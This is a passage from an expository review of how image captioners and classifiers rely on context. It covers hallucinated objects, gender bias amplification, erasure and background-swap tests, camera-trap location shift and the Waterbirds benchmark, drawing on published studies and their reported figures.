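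Suppose a photograph shows a person and a giraffe on open ground, and a program captions it "a person on a bench watching a giraffe next to a tree". The caption mentions three of COCO's 80 object types (person, bench and giraffe), but the photograph contains no bench. CHAIRi is therefore 1/3, and CHAIRs is 1/1 because the only caption contains a hallucination. If the program also correctly captions a second photograph "a zebra in a field", CHAIRi falls to 1/4 and CHAIRs to 1/2.

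The tree is absent too, but CHAIR does not count it because trees are not among the 80 types. CHAIR therefore cannot be used to test the popular story about giraffes and trees. It also does not measure errors in colour, number or action.

Rohrbach and colleagues decided which objects a photograph contains by combining COCO's object labels with the photograph's five human captions, using a list of synonyms that maps "player" to "person", for example. With either source alone, the measure counted some objects as hallucinated that were in the photograph. COCO labels only dining tables, whereas people also write "table" for a coffee table, and people leave many visible objects out of their captions.

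### Better scores and more hallucinations

Rohrbach and colleagues applied CHAIR to a range of captioners, all of which used a recurrent network to write the sentence. Some had an attention mechanism, which weights parts of the image differently for each word. Most came in two versions, one with ordinary training on human captions and one with further "self-critical" training. This is a form of reinforcement learning that directly optimizes CIDEr, a standard score for how closely a caption resembles the human ones.

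| Captioner | CIDEr, ordinary | Captions with a hallucination, ordinary | CIDEr, self-critical | Captions with a hallucination, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN (no attention) | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC (no attention) | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In (attention) | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown (attention) | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB (attention to detected regions) | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |
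| Neural Baby Talk (uses detected objects) | 105.1 | 7.4% | – | – |

Under ordinary training, captioners with higher CIDEr scores mostly hallucinated less. Neural Baby Talk was an exception, with the fewest hallucinations but only the third-highest score. Self-critical training raised the scores of all five captioners that had it, but three of them hallucinated more often afterwards. TopDown gained almost ten points of CIDEr, while the share of its captions containing a hallucination rose by more than half. Biten and colleagues later found that two standard captioners also hallucinated more after self-critical training.

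Another captioner showed the reverse when its developers trained it against a second network that tried to tell its captions from human ones. Its CIDEr score was lower than the ordinary version's (79.3 versus 100.4), and so was the share of its captions that contained a hallucination (8.2% versus 10.7%).

CIDEr can score a caption with a hallucinated object above an accurate one, because it measures overlap with human captions, and one wrong noun lowers the score only slightly if enough of the other words match. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, a caption that placed her on a nonexistent bench scored 0.87, while one that mentioned only the woman and the phone scored 0.54. When Rohrbach and colleagues asked people to rate 2,500 captions, adding CHAIRi to CIDEr raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. This modest improvement suggests that hallucinations lower people's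 ratings more than they lower CIDEr scores.

### Tracing errors to the image or the words

Hallucinations also became more common when Rohrbach and colleagues used a split of COCO in which the test captions contained pairs of objects that never appeared together in a training caption. The share rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown and from 15.4% to 21.3% for FC. The test photographs were also different, so the unfamiliar pairs may not account for the whole increase. Neural Baby Talk improved, but its object detector had been trained on some of the test photographs.

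To trace the errors, the team trained two helper models. An image model predicted objects from the image alone, using the same visual features as the captioner, and a word model predicted each word from the preceding words alone. If a captioner hallucinates a fork, and the word model ranks "fork" highly while the image model gives it a low probability, the error more likely came from the language prior.

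The researchers then removed parts of TopDown step by step until it was equivalent to FC, and compared the five resulting versions. Between 7.5% and 18.2% of the objects these versions mentioned were hallucinated. Errors agreed more with the image model in the versions that hallucinated less, and more with the word model in those that hallucinated more. On the unfamiliar pairs, agreement with the image model was lower, and agreement with the word model was similar for all five versions. FC's errors agreed more with the word model early in training and more with the image model later, which suggests that it learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture.

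This evidence comes from five versions of one design and is only a correlation. The surroundings may have caused an error even when the captioner agrees with the image model, because the image model learned from the same photographs and may itself predict a surfboard from a beach. The comparison helps show which half of the captioner is at fault, but both halves can learn from co-occurrence.

The wording of the captions also points to the language prior. The dining table was the most common hallucination in nearly every captioner, and it often followed "sitting" or "top". On average, the hallucinated object was the sixth word in a nine-word sentence, by which point the earlier words leave few likely endings. One error could also lead to another, such as a hallucinated chair after a hallucinated cat, or a frisbee after a dog. When Rohrbach and colleagues reran TopDown with a rule that blocked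 the names of absent objects, the words after the blocked one also changed in 47.3% of cases.

*Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* later changed the language prior directly. A captioner trained on web data described one photograph as "a photo of the large giraffe". The researchers then combined its word probabilities with those of a separate language model, which had 20 COCO captions as examples but no access to the image. The new caption described a giraffe in a tall tree. The same change added a zebra to the caption for a photograph of two elephants. The captioner and the photographs stayed the same, so the language model must have caused the difference. These are only two captions, but the language model also raised the average CIDEr score from 21.8 to 57.4, so a large gain in score again came with invented details.

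### Exaggerating the links in the data

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that two recognition programs exaggerated how often things appeared together in their training data, and called this bias amplification. One program identified the activity in a photograph and who was doing what, and the other listed the objects in COCO images together with the gender of the person. Neither wrote captions. Gender here means whether the people who labelled or captioned the image wrote "man" or "woman".

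In the first program's training set, women were the cooks in about 66% of the cooking pictures. In its predictions for new pictures, that share rose to 84%. Averaged over all activities, the tilt towards one gender grew by 5 percentage points. It grew by 7.2 points for activities in which that gender already had more than 70% of the training pictures. For objects in COCO, the average increase was between 3 and 4 points. The results varied a good deal, and the tilt grew for fewer than half of the activities (46%).

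Simple arithmetic shows how exaggeration can arise. Suppose the cook's gender is clear in half of the pictures, and the program answers "woman" in all the others. It then reports women in 0.5 × 66% + 0.5 × 100% = 83% of the pictures. Always answering "woman" is the most accurate policy for the unclear half. It is right 66% of the time, whereas giving each answer as often as it is true would be right only 55% of the time. Ordinary training rewards accuracy and does not require the program to preserve the original proportions. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their figures.

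"Men Also Like Shopping" (2017) adjusted predictions across the whole test set until each gender ratio was close to the one in training. This cut average bias amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for COCO objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the method corrects only the overall ratios, so the model's predictions of gender still depend on context such as a kitchen. It also assumes that new pictures have the same proportions as the training pictures.

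### Training a captioner to use the person

In *Women Also Snowboard*, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) looked for the same problem in a captioner of the Show and Tell type. Their COCO images showed about three men for every woman. With ordinary training, the captioner used a male word for 34.1% of the women and a female word for 4.2% of the men. It also tied gender to objects. Among captions that mention a motorcycle and a person, the person was a man in 40% of those written by humans and 81% of those written by the captioner.

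They added two terms to the loss function:

- The confusion term uses a copy of the image in which a flat colour covers the person. It penalises any difference between the probabilities of "woman" and "man", because nothing that remains in the picture should decide between them.
- The confidence term uses the full image. If the human caption says "woman", the penalty is the probability of "man" divided by that of "woman". With probabilities of 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", for example, it is 0.4. A neutral word costs nothing here.

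They also tried the more obvious remedy of resampling the training images so that women and men were equally common.

| Training | Errors, three men per woman | Errors, equal numbers | Women described as men | Men described as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 19.3% | 34.1% | 4.2% |
| Resampled to equal numbers | 12.9% | 18.3% | 33.8% | 4.4% |
| Confusion term only | 12.4% | 17.4% | 30.4% | 5.1% |
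| Confidence term only | 7.6% | 10.1% | 16.0% | 4.2% |
| Both terms | 7.0% | 8.1% | 13.0% | 4.6% |

Resampling had little effect. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that equal totals can leave individual correlations in place, such as the one between women and umbrellas, and that balancing every such combination is impractical with a large vocabulary. The confidence term accounts for most of the improvement, although only the confusion term directly addresses the surroundings.

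Part of the improvement came from using neutral words such as "person" instead of naming a gender. Errors on women fell by 21 points, with about half of that drop replaced by the right word and half by neutral words. For men, the share of captions with the right word fell from 75% to 59%, almost entirely because neutral words became more common. A neutral word may be quite reasonable when a snowboarder's face is hidden. Human captions are a poor guide in such cases, because people often write "man" without being able to tell.

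Hendricks and colleagues also covered small patches of each image in turn to find which one most affected the gender word. That patch lay on the person 42.8% of the time with ordinary training and 53.7% with both terms, compared with 21.3% for a patch chosen at random. Men still appeared in 65% of the captions with a motorcycle and a person. The new training therefore weakened the dependence on context but left much of it.

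### Rewriting captions to break up familiar pairs

Biten and colleagues argued that more data "from the same biased world" would not stop hallucination, because the same objects would keep appearing together. They did not test this, though one would expect it from a bias in how data are collected. They changed the captions they already had so that every pair of objects would appear together about equally often.

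The method needs a captioner that receives a list of object labels along with the image features. During training, the program alters the captions of a random half of the examples. It removes the adjectives and replaces one object with another, so that "a person is playing with a dog" becomes "a fork is playing with a dog", and makes the same substitution in the list of labels. The most effective version favours rare object pairs and updates its count of every pair as it goes, so that no new pair becomes too common.

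| Share of captions with a hallucination | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original captioner | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| With object labels as an extra input | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| With labels and altered captions | 5.9% | 6.2% |

The labels improved both captioners more than the altered captions did. For UpDown, the altered captions removed about 25 more hallucinating captions out of 5,000, too few to be convincing from a single comparison. The gain for AoA was about 45.

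Training on altered captions also taught the captioner to rely less on the scene and more on the object detector's labels. The photograph is not edited, so it still shows a person with the dog, while the caption and the label list both include a fork. The captioner can reproduce such a caption only by following the list. Biten and colleagues confirmed this by withholding one input at a time. Without image features, UpDown with labels hallucinated in 35.8% of its captions, and training on altered captions reduced this to 20.2%. Without the labels, the altered captions raised the rate slightly, from 9.2% to 9.8%. How well the method works therefore depends on the detector. With perfect labels, the altered captions reduced the rate from 4.5% to 3.6% for UpDown and from 4.4% to 2.7% for AoA.

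### Describing combinations missing from training

A captioner that has learned which words go together may also fail to mention something that is there. In *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*, Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019) tested this with 24 combinations of ordinary words, such as "white horse", "red bus" and a man eating. They removed examples of a chosen combination from the training set but kept examples that used its words separately. A captioner could learn "white" from trucks and "horse" from brown horses without ever seeing the two words together in a caption.

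At least one person had used the missing combination to describe each test image. A captioner succeeded on an image if any of its five captions applied the adjective or verb to the right noun. The two captioners succeeded on 3.0% and 6.5% of the images. The better one succeeded on 33.3% when trained on all of COCO, including those combinations.

Even that figure looks low, mainly because people seldom mention the same details. When at least one of the five people describing an image used the combination, on average only 1.57 of them did. On images where all five used it, the fully trained captioner succeeded 75.2% of the time.

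The captioners usually named the objects correctly but left out the new combination. One described a small plane as a "white and green airplane", and a man eating as a man sitting with a plate of food. These captions may be true, so CHAIR would count no errors in them.

Nikolaus and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to the part of the program that writes the sentence. Their evidence came from a different kind of model, which ranks existing captions by how well they fit an image. It had to pick out the correct captions from a large set in which the others contained only one of the two words. Its success rate was 46.3% without the combinations in training and 47.0% with them. Choosing a caption is easier than composing one, so these percentages are not comparable with the captioners' results, but leaving out the combinations barely lowered the ranking model's success rate. The image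 features evidently contained enough information to recognise a white horse.

The team then built a captioner that also learned to rank captions and used that ranking to choose among its own candidates. The success rate rose from 6.5% to 13.2%. Ranking can promote an unusual caption only if the captioner has already produced it, which it usually had not. The new captioner's captions had lower BLEU and CIDEr scores, but 93.6% of them were new sentences, compared with 56.4% for the better of the original captioners.

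### Extra trees, empty fields and too many giraffes

Individual outputs are the best-known evidence for context errors but also the weakest, because people tend to share the funniest ones. They can still show that a particular error occurs. Aneja, Deshpande and Schwing print the caption "a zebra standing next to a tree in a field" in the *Supplementary Material* to their work on a captioner without a recurrent network. The human-written caption includes two zebras on plains and no tree. The captioner probably hallucinated the tree, but this is not certain because people do not mention everything they see.

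The five giraffe photographs on the same pages do not support the idea that captioners always add a tree. The new captioner mentioned a tree for two of them, as did the human captions. For two others, the human captions mentioned a tree or a forest, but the captioner described the giraffes as being in a field. The fifth shows giraffes near a road with a bus, and the captioner left out the bus. Elsewhere, both this captioner and a recurrent one described a person in an alley with sheep as a man walking down a street with a dog.

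Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who writes about the oddities of neural networks, described similar mistakes in Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018). Microsoft's Azure image service tagged sheep in photographs of green hillsides that contained none. Image recognisers also mislabelled real sheep in unusual places, as cats when they were indoors and as dogs when they were on leashes or in someone's arms. Goats in trees were labelled as birds, or possibly giraffes. In these examples, the setting led the software to name an absent animal or misname a real one. Shane does not report how often either error occurred, and she had asked her readers to suggest strange pictures.

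Her remarks about giraffes concern a different problem. In the Penumbric interview *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, she recalled that image recognisers tended to answer "giraffe" when they had no good answer, as if they had seen a lot of giraffes. The Nautilus article mentions a rumour that the training data contained too many. If so, the cause was how often people had photographed giraffes, not what stood beside them. If giraffes make up 10% of the training pictures instead of 1%, the starting odds of "giraffe" rise from 1:99 to 1:9 for every image, with or without a tree. The remedies also differ, because adding photographs of giraffes on open ground would weaken the link with trees but make giraffes even more common in the data.

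## Recognition tested outside the usual surroundings, 2018–2021

A classifier has no language prior, so if it misses a keyboard whenever the monitor is gone, the fault lies in how it uses the image. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers measured this dependence on context by erasing objects from photographs, sorting real photographs by what else they contained, testing on pictures of the same animals in new places, and pasting objects onto other backgrounds. Each method also changes something besides the context, which limits what researchers can conclude from the results.

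### Erasing one object at a time

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) used a neural network to erase objects from COCO photographs. COCO includes the outline of every labelled object, so a program can cut the object out and the network can fill the hole with plausible background.

Take a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a monitor. Erasing the monitor leaves a keyboard without its usual context, and erasing the keyboard leaves the context without a keyboard. A keyboard classifier should give the first picture the higher score. In general, for an object c and any other object k in an image I, it should satisfy

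score for c (I without k) ≥ score for c (I without c)

This requirement is mild because the classifier only has to rank a picture with a keyboard above the same picture without one, even if it isn't confident about the lone keyboard. It still failed on one of the printed examples, scoring 4.67 when the keyboard was missing and 1.99 when the keyboard was present but the monitors were missing.

Shetty and colleagues counted violations in two ways. On the strict count, a photograph fails if erasing any single companion lowers the score below that of the picture without the object. The softer count uses the average score across these erasures. Their classifier had a mean average precision of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the published result for its design. It failed on 34% of cases by the strict count and 24% by the softer one. The classifier for computer mice violated the strict condition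 95% of the time, despite an average precision of 0.88.

They then trained two more classifiers on a mixture of original and edited photographs. One simply received extra pictures with a random object erased and its label deleted. For the other, the loss function also penalized each violation of the inequality by the difference between the two scores.

| Training | Precision on COCO | Violations, strict | Violations, average | Precision on UnRel |
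|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.60 | 34% | 24% | 0.50 |
| With random erasures | 0.61 | 32% | 22% | 0.54 |
| With erasures and penalty | 0.60 | 25% | 14% | 0.52 |

UnRel is a collection of real photographs of unusual combinations, which its makers found with searches such as "person ride giraffe". Shetty and colleagues used 1,071 of its images, covering 29 of COCO's object types. The penalty greatly reduced violations but raised precision on UnRel by only 0.02. Random erasures raised precision by 0.04, though they hardly affected violations.

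One possible reason for this mismatch is that a classifier can learn to detect the filled-in patch. In training, every patch meant that a label had been removed, so a classifier could pass the erasing test more often by treating patches as evidence that an object was absent, without being any better on real photographs. Shetty and colleagues did not test for this.

They did check for editing artefacts in a second task, semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. Erasing a car noticeably changed the labelling of the road in 21% of photographs and of the sidewalk in 22%. As a control, they left the car in place and erased a patch of the same shape on the opposite side of the image. In the examples they print, the labels stayed almost the same, so the missing car, not the editing, had caused the change. The network also did worse on real photographs without cars, where the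 overlap between the predicted and correct areas of sidewalk was 0.40, compared with 0.67 in photographs with cars. Training on edited images raised the overlap to 0.46 in photographs without cars and lowered it slightly, to 0.65, in those with cars.

Shetty and colleagues also trained a classifier only on photographs with at least two labelled objects and tested it on unedited photographs with just one. Its precision was 0.58, compared with 0.62 for a classifier trained on all the photographs. Training with erasures and the penalty raised the first classifier's precision to 0.60. Some of the drop from 0.62 to 0.58 probably came from having 30,000 training photographs instead of 39,000, because precision on photographs with several objects also fell, from 0.57 to 0.55.

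### Why giraffes were easy to recognise

Shetty and colleagues plotted accuracy against violations for each object type in the erasing test. The classifiers for giraffes, zebras and elephants were highly accurate and robust to the removal of objects that usually appear with these animals. This finding appears in one sentence of an appendix, without separate percentages, but it is directly relevant to the best-known story about context errors.

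Shetty and colleagues describe these animals as visually distinct. A giraffe's neck and coat look unlike anything else among COCO's 80 object types. In the odds calculation for the invented table, a missing tree made no practical difference once the evidence from the body was strong enough. They say trouble arises when a small or inconspicuous object usually appears with something easier to detect. A computer mouse is often a pale blob beside a large monitor, and a skateboard may be a thin line under a person.

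The test may make giraffe classifiers look more robust than they are. A photograph with many labelled objects has more chances to fail the strict count, and photographs of giraffes probably contain fewer labelled objects than photographs of a mouse on a desk. Shetty and colleagues also erased only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, which excludes close-ups.

More importantly, they erased only the objects labelled in COCO, which do not include trees, so a giraffe classifier that gave some weight to trees could easily have passed the test. It is unlikely to have relied on them heavily, though, because COCO has many street and park scenes with trees, and a classifier with high average precision must rank most giraffe photographs above those.

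The giraffe case is therefore better evidence about captioning than about recognising giraffes. The giraffe, familiar phrasing and a few ambiguous green pixels can all make a captioning model more likely to write "tree". But once the neck is visible, the tree does little to help a classifier recognise the giraffe.

### Sorting real photographs by context

Singh and colleagues avoided editing altogether by comparing real photographs of an object with and without its usual companion. They measured a classifier's dependence on a companion z when recognising an object b with a ratio:

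bias(b, z) = average predicted probability of b in images of b with z / average predicted probability of b in images of b without z

A ratio of 1 means the companion makes no difference on average. For each of COCO's 80 object types, Singh and colleagues took the companion with the highest ratio, provided it appeared in at least 20% of the object's images. They then kept the 20 object types with the highest ratios. The ratio was 1.76 for cups and dining tables, 2.28 for skis and people, and 7.36 for skateboards and people.

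The companions could include COCO-Stuff's background materials as well as objects, so this measure covers some of what the erasing test missed. Giraffes are not on the list, which ends at 1.76, so no common companion of giraffes can have had a higher ratio. This limit is loose, because giraffes would still miss the list if the average predicted probability of "giraffe" fell from 0.95 with trees to 0.60 without, a ratio of 1.58.

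For the 20 listed types, mean average precision (on a 0–100 scale from here on) was 66.2 on images with the usual companion and 24.5 on images without it. For skis, the figures were 91.5 with a person and 2.8 without one.

These gaps overstate the effect of context because average precision depends on how many images of the object there are to find. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the study from scratch and published the counts. The test set had 984 images of skis with a person, 9 without, and 39,511 with no skis. Suppose a classifier treated both kinds of ski image alike, and half of each kind scored above all but ten of the images without skis. In the test on skis with a person, 492 of the top 502 images would show skis, a precision of 98%. In the test on skis without a person, four or five of the top 14 or 15 would, a precision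 of about 31%, so the classifier would appear to depend on people even though it did not.

Cups and clocks do not have this problem, because the test set contains almost equal numbers of each with and without the companion object. Precision still differed by about 35 points. For cups it was 68.1 with a dining table and 33.0 without one, and for clocks it was 84.5 with a building and 49.6 without one. Context may not explain the whole gap, since a clock on a tower and a clock on a bedside table are different objects in different poses, and sorting real photographs cannot hold the object constant.

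### Splitting the features

The main remedy that Singh and colleagues proposed works on the last stage of the classifier. The network summarises an image in 2,048 numbers, and its score for skis is a weighted sum of them. They divided the numbers into two halves, so that

score = (weights₁ × half₁) + (weights₂ × half₂)

When a training image shows skis without a person, the program replaces the second half with its recent average and does not update the corresponding weights. The classifier can then learn from that image only through the first half, which should come to represent the skis themselves. For other images, both halves train normally, so the classifier can still learn that a person makes skis more likely. After training, it uses both halves for every image.

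The rare images also get extra weight in the loss function, equal to the square root of the ratio of common to rare images, and never less than 3. For skis, with 2,180 training images that show a person and 29 that do not, the weight is about 8.7. (Singh and colleagues had given 2,209 as the number with a person, but Kim and colleagues found that this was the total. The share without a person is 1.3% either way.)

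The following table compares this method with other ways of training. One penalises the classifier if the image regions it uses for an object overlap with those it uses for the companion. The precision figures are averages over the 20 types.

| Training | Without companion: original | Without companion: replication | With companion: original | With companion: replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
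| Penalty for overlapping regions | 26.4 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Tenfold weight on rare images | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Training images with companions removed | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |

Kim and colleagues confirmed the main claim on COCO-Stuff. In both studies, feature splitting raised precision without the companion by about four points and barely lowered it when the companion was there. Eighteen of the 20 most biased object types were the same, and giraffes were again not on the list. Neither half of the method worked alone. Precision was 23.6 with splitting but no extra weight and 24.0 with the extra weight but no splitting, both about level with ordinary training.

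In both studies, six kinds of sports equipment account for all of the average gain: skis, snowboards, skateboards, tennis rackets, baseball gloves and sports balls. The figure for skis without a person rose from 2.8 to 27.0 in the original and from 5.4 to 26.8 in the replication. Results for the other 14 types, taken together, got slightly worse. The six types have only 118 test images without a person, including nine of skis, so recognising two or three more pairs of skis can change the result a lot. However, two independent teams found large gains for the same objects.

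The bias ratio is also unreliable for rare cases. Singh and colleagues reported a ratio of 339 for baseball gloves and people, while the replication reported 31. Only 19 training images show a glove without a person, and both teams computed the ratio on a fifth of the training set, which would include about four of those images.

Results on other datasets were mixed. Feature splitting helped with clothing attributes in both studies. For animal attributes without their usual companion, Singh and colleagues reported a gain from 19.4 to 20.8, but the replication found a small loss, from 19.5 to 19.2. Both teams also tested the COCO classifiers on UnRel, using the three object types it shares with the 20. Average precision rose from 42.0 to 52.1 in the original and from 43.0 to 49.9 in the replication. But the increase in the replication came from skateboards, which appear in 12 images, while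 precision for cars, which appear in 198, went from 70.0 to 70.8.

### The same animals in front of new cameras

Camera traps let researchers vary an animal's surroundings without editing images or searching for unusual ones. Biologists fix the cameras in place, and heat or motion triggers them, so nobody frames the individual pictures and the background hardly changes from one to the next.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 kinds of animal. They trained a classifier on 13,553 images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken at those locations on other days and on images from nine other locations. Because all the cameras were in one region, the species stayed the same across locations.

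| Share of images misclassified | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cropped, counting a burst as correct if any frame is | 5.52% | 12.06% |

Error rates on single images more than doubled at new locations, with or without cropping. Cropping reduced the gap between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, so the scenery away from the animal probably accounts for some of the loss. It cannot be the only cause, because a gap remained after cropping. A crop still includes some of the ground and bushes around the animal, and a new location may also bring a different camera, different lighting at night and a different viewing angle. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of changing location, not the effect of background alone.

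Each location had its own mix of species, so a classifier could have learned to identify animals partly by the background. If one camera mostly caught raccoons, for example, the creek in its images would predict "raccoon". The overall mix of species was similar in the two sets of test images, so it is unlikely that the animals at the new locations were just harder to recognize.

More pictures from the same cameras helped little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations rose from 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training location to 83.0% with half, but only to 83.4% with all of them. This would be expected from collection bias, because more photographs from the same locations add no new backgrounds.

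Beery and colleagues also estimated that a classifier needed 500 training examples of an animal to reach a given error rate at familiar locations and 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. The 20-fold difference is a rough estimate because it comes from straight lines fitted to widely scattered points, and the number of examples explained only about a quarter of the variation in error. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten made little difference, although the researchers expected the gap between familiar and new locations to narrow with far more than ten.

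Moving to new locations reduced accuracy less for detecting animals than for identifying their species. A detector, which draws a box around each animal, had an average precision of 77.1 at familiar locations and 70.2 at new ones. When Beery and colleagues used the most confident frame from each burst, the scores were 84.8 and 84.1. New surroundings therefore hardly affected whether the network could find an animal in a burst, but the classifier still often named the wrong species there.

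Recognition in a new region is harder still. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses because the backgrounds change and the new region has species that were missing from the training set. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the photographs from the Southwest, along with others from the Serengeti, to test recognition across regions. Such tests are closer to what a conservation project needs, but they are less useful for measuring the effect of context alone.

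### Objects pasted onto other backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed the backgrounds of photographs while keeping the objects the same. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and used a program to cut out the main object. They then pasted each object onto a background from another image of the same class or from an image of a randomly chosen class.

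The same-class version is the control. Both versions have rough edges and traces of the old background, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a background that does not match the object's class. The table gives results for one network design, ResNet-50, trained either on all of ImageNet or only on images from the nine classes.

| Accuracy on | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
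|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Loss due to the wrong class of background | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Both networks lost about 20 points of accuracy from the first row to the third, but the control shows that the background caused only part of the drop. In the network trained on all of ImageNet, cutting and pasting lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, more than twice as much as the wrong background did. In the other network, the wrong background had the larger effect. Across all the designs tested, the wrong background lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes.

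Networks can also often identify an object's class from the background alone. Those trained on images with the object removed were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of this accuracy came from the rectangle left by the removal, since its size is a clue to the object. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background images, where it could use little besides the rectangle.

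In the study's most quoted result, Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because they tried many backgrounds for each object. The most misleading insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, but most backgrounds were much less effective. The 87.5% figure would matter most to someone worried about deliberate attempts to fool the network.

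Xiao and colleagues also found that the network classified about 35% of images correctly with their original background but not with a random one. The network may not have needed the original background in these cases, because the new background could have misled it or the cutting could have damaged the object. A plain background cannot suggest the wrong class in the same way, but it is unlike most training photographs. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three neutral backgrounds (black, white and random noise), which makes it easier to tell whether a result depends on one of them.

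Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size directly by training networks on sets from a quarter to four times the size of their basic set, or roughly 11,000 to 180,000 images. With more images, accuracy improved on every kind of test image, but a wrong background still reduced it by about the same amount. The extra images came from the same source, so they presumably contained the same links between objects and backgrounds.

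This does not explain why networks trained on all of ImageNet lose less accuracy. One idea was that many dog breeds appear against similar backgrounds, so a network has to use the dog itself to tell them apart. But training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the loss by only 2.3 points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that images of other classes may help, or that the effect needs more images of the nine classes than ImageNet has.

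### What the usual surroundings contribute

Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images of objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the object. This network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on random backgrounds than one trained on the original photographs, but less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

Singh and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave images of an object without its companion ten times the usual weight. Precision rose by 5.9 points on images without the companion and fell by 5.4 points on images with it. In the replication, the gain was 4.6 points and the loss was 5.0.

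Singh and colleagues' most dramatic evidence for the value of context has not replicated as well. When they discarded every training image that showed one of the 20 objects with its companion, precision on images with companions dropped from 66.2 to 28.7. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, and precision fell only 5.4 points, to 59.6. Even this smaller loss may be partly due to having fewer examples, since the procedure discards 29,332 of the 82,783 training images.

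Some dependence on context is reasonable. In the segmentation tests, Shetty and colleagues found that erasing the plant from a plant pot changed the pot's label half the time, often to "trash can". An empty pot looks rather like a trash can, and a person might make the same mistake.

A network can also become better at using backgrounds and yet be misled by them less. Xiao and colleagues compared five networks trained on all of ImageNet. The least accurate identified 15.7% of images from the background alone, and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points when the background was wrong. The most accurate identified 20.6% from the background alone, but its accuracy fell by only 7.8 points. This fits the odds calculation if the evidence from the object also became stronger.

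## Why training settles on the shortcut, 2018–2026

In the invented table of giraffes and trees, 320 of the 2,000 photographs contradict the rule that a tree means a giraffe. Using the tree still makes sense if the animals are hard to see, but networks also rely on context when the object is clearly visible and would be enough on its own. In those cases, training has found a solution that uses the context, even though a solution that ignores it would fit the training set equally well.

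Most work on this question uses linear classifiers, which researchers can prove theorems about, and artificial datasets, where they can set the strength of each clue. The resulting explanations differ in their assumptions about the object and in whether they imply that a larger dataset would help.

### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual test case, Waterbirds. The dataset combines birds from one collection of photographs with backgrounds from another, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The classifier has to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Of the four combinations of bird and background, landbirds on land are the largest group. Waterbirds on land are the smallest, with 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. Every bird has a new background, so traces of cutting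 and pasting do not reveal which images are out of context.

The table shows the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, after ordinary training. One version trained until it fitted the data, another had a strong penalty on large weights, and a third stopped early.

| Ordinary training on Waterbirds | Training images, average | Training images, worst group | Test images, average | Test images, worst group |
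|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until it fits the data | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| With a strong penalty on weights | 97.6% | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped early | 86.2% | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The first network classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training, yet it got 40% of the test images in its worst group wrong. What it learned from the rare training images did not carry over well to new ones. The other two versions could not fit every image, and they did badly on the worst group even in training. Mistakes on 56 of the 4,795 images add little to the average loss.

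Having more rare images does not guarantee a better result. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Average test accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%. The smallest group in this dataset had about 25 times as many images as the smallest group in Waterbirds, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

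### The smallest weights that fit

A small calculation shows how a classifier can fit such images and still depend on context. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "waterbird" if the sum is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The core feature equals y in every image. The context feature is twice as large, +2 for water and −2 for land, as it might be if the background fills most of the picture.

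score = (core weight × core feature) + (context weight × context feature)

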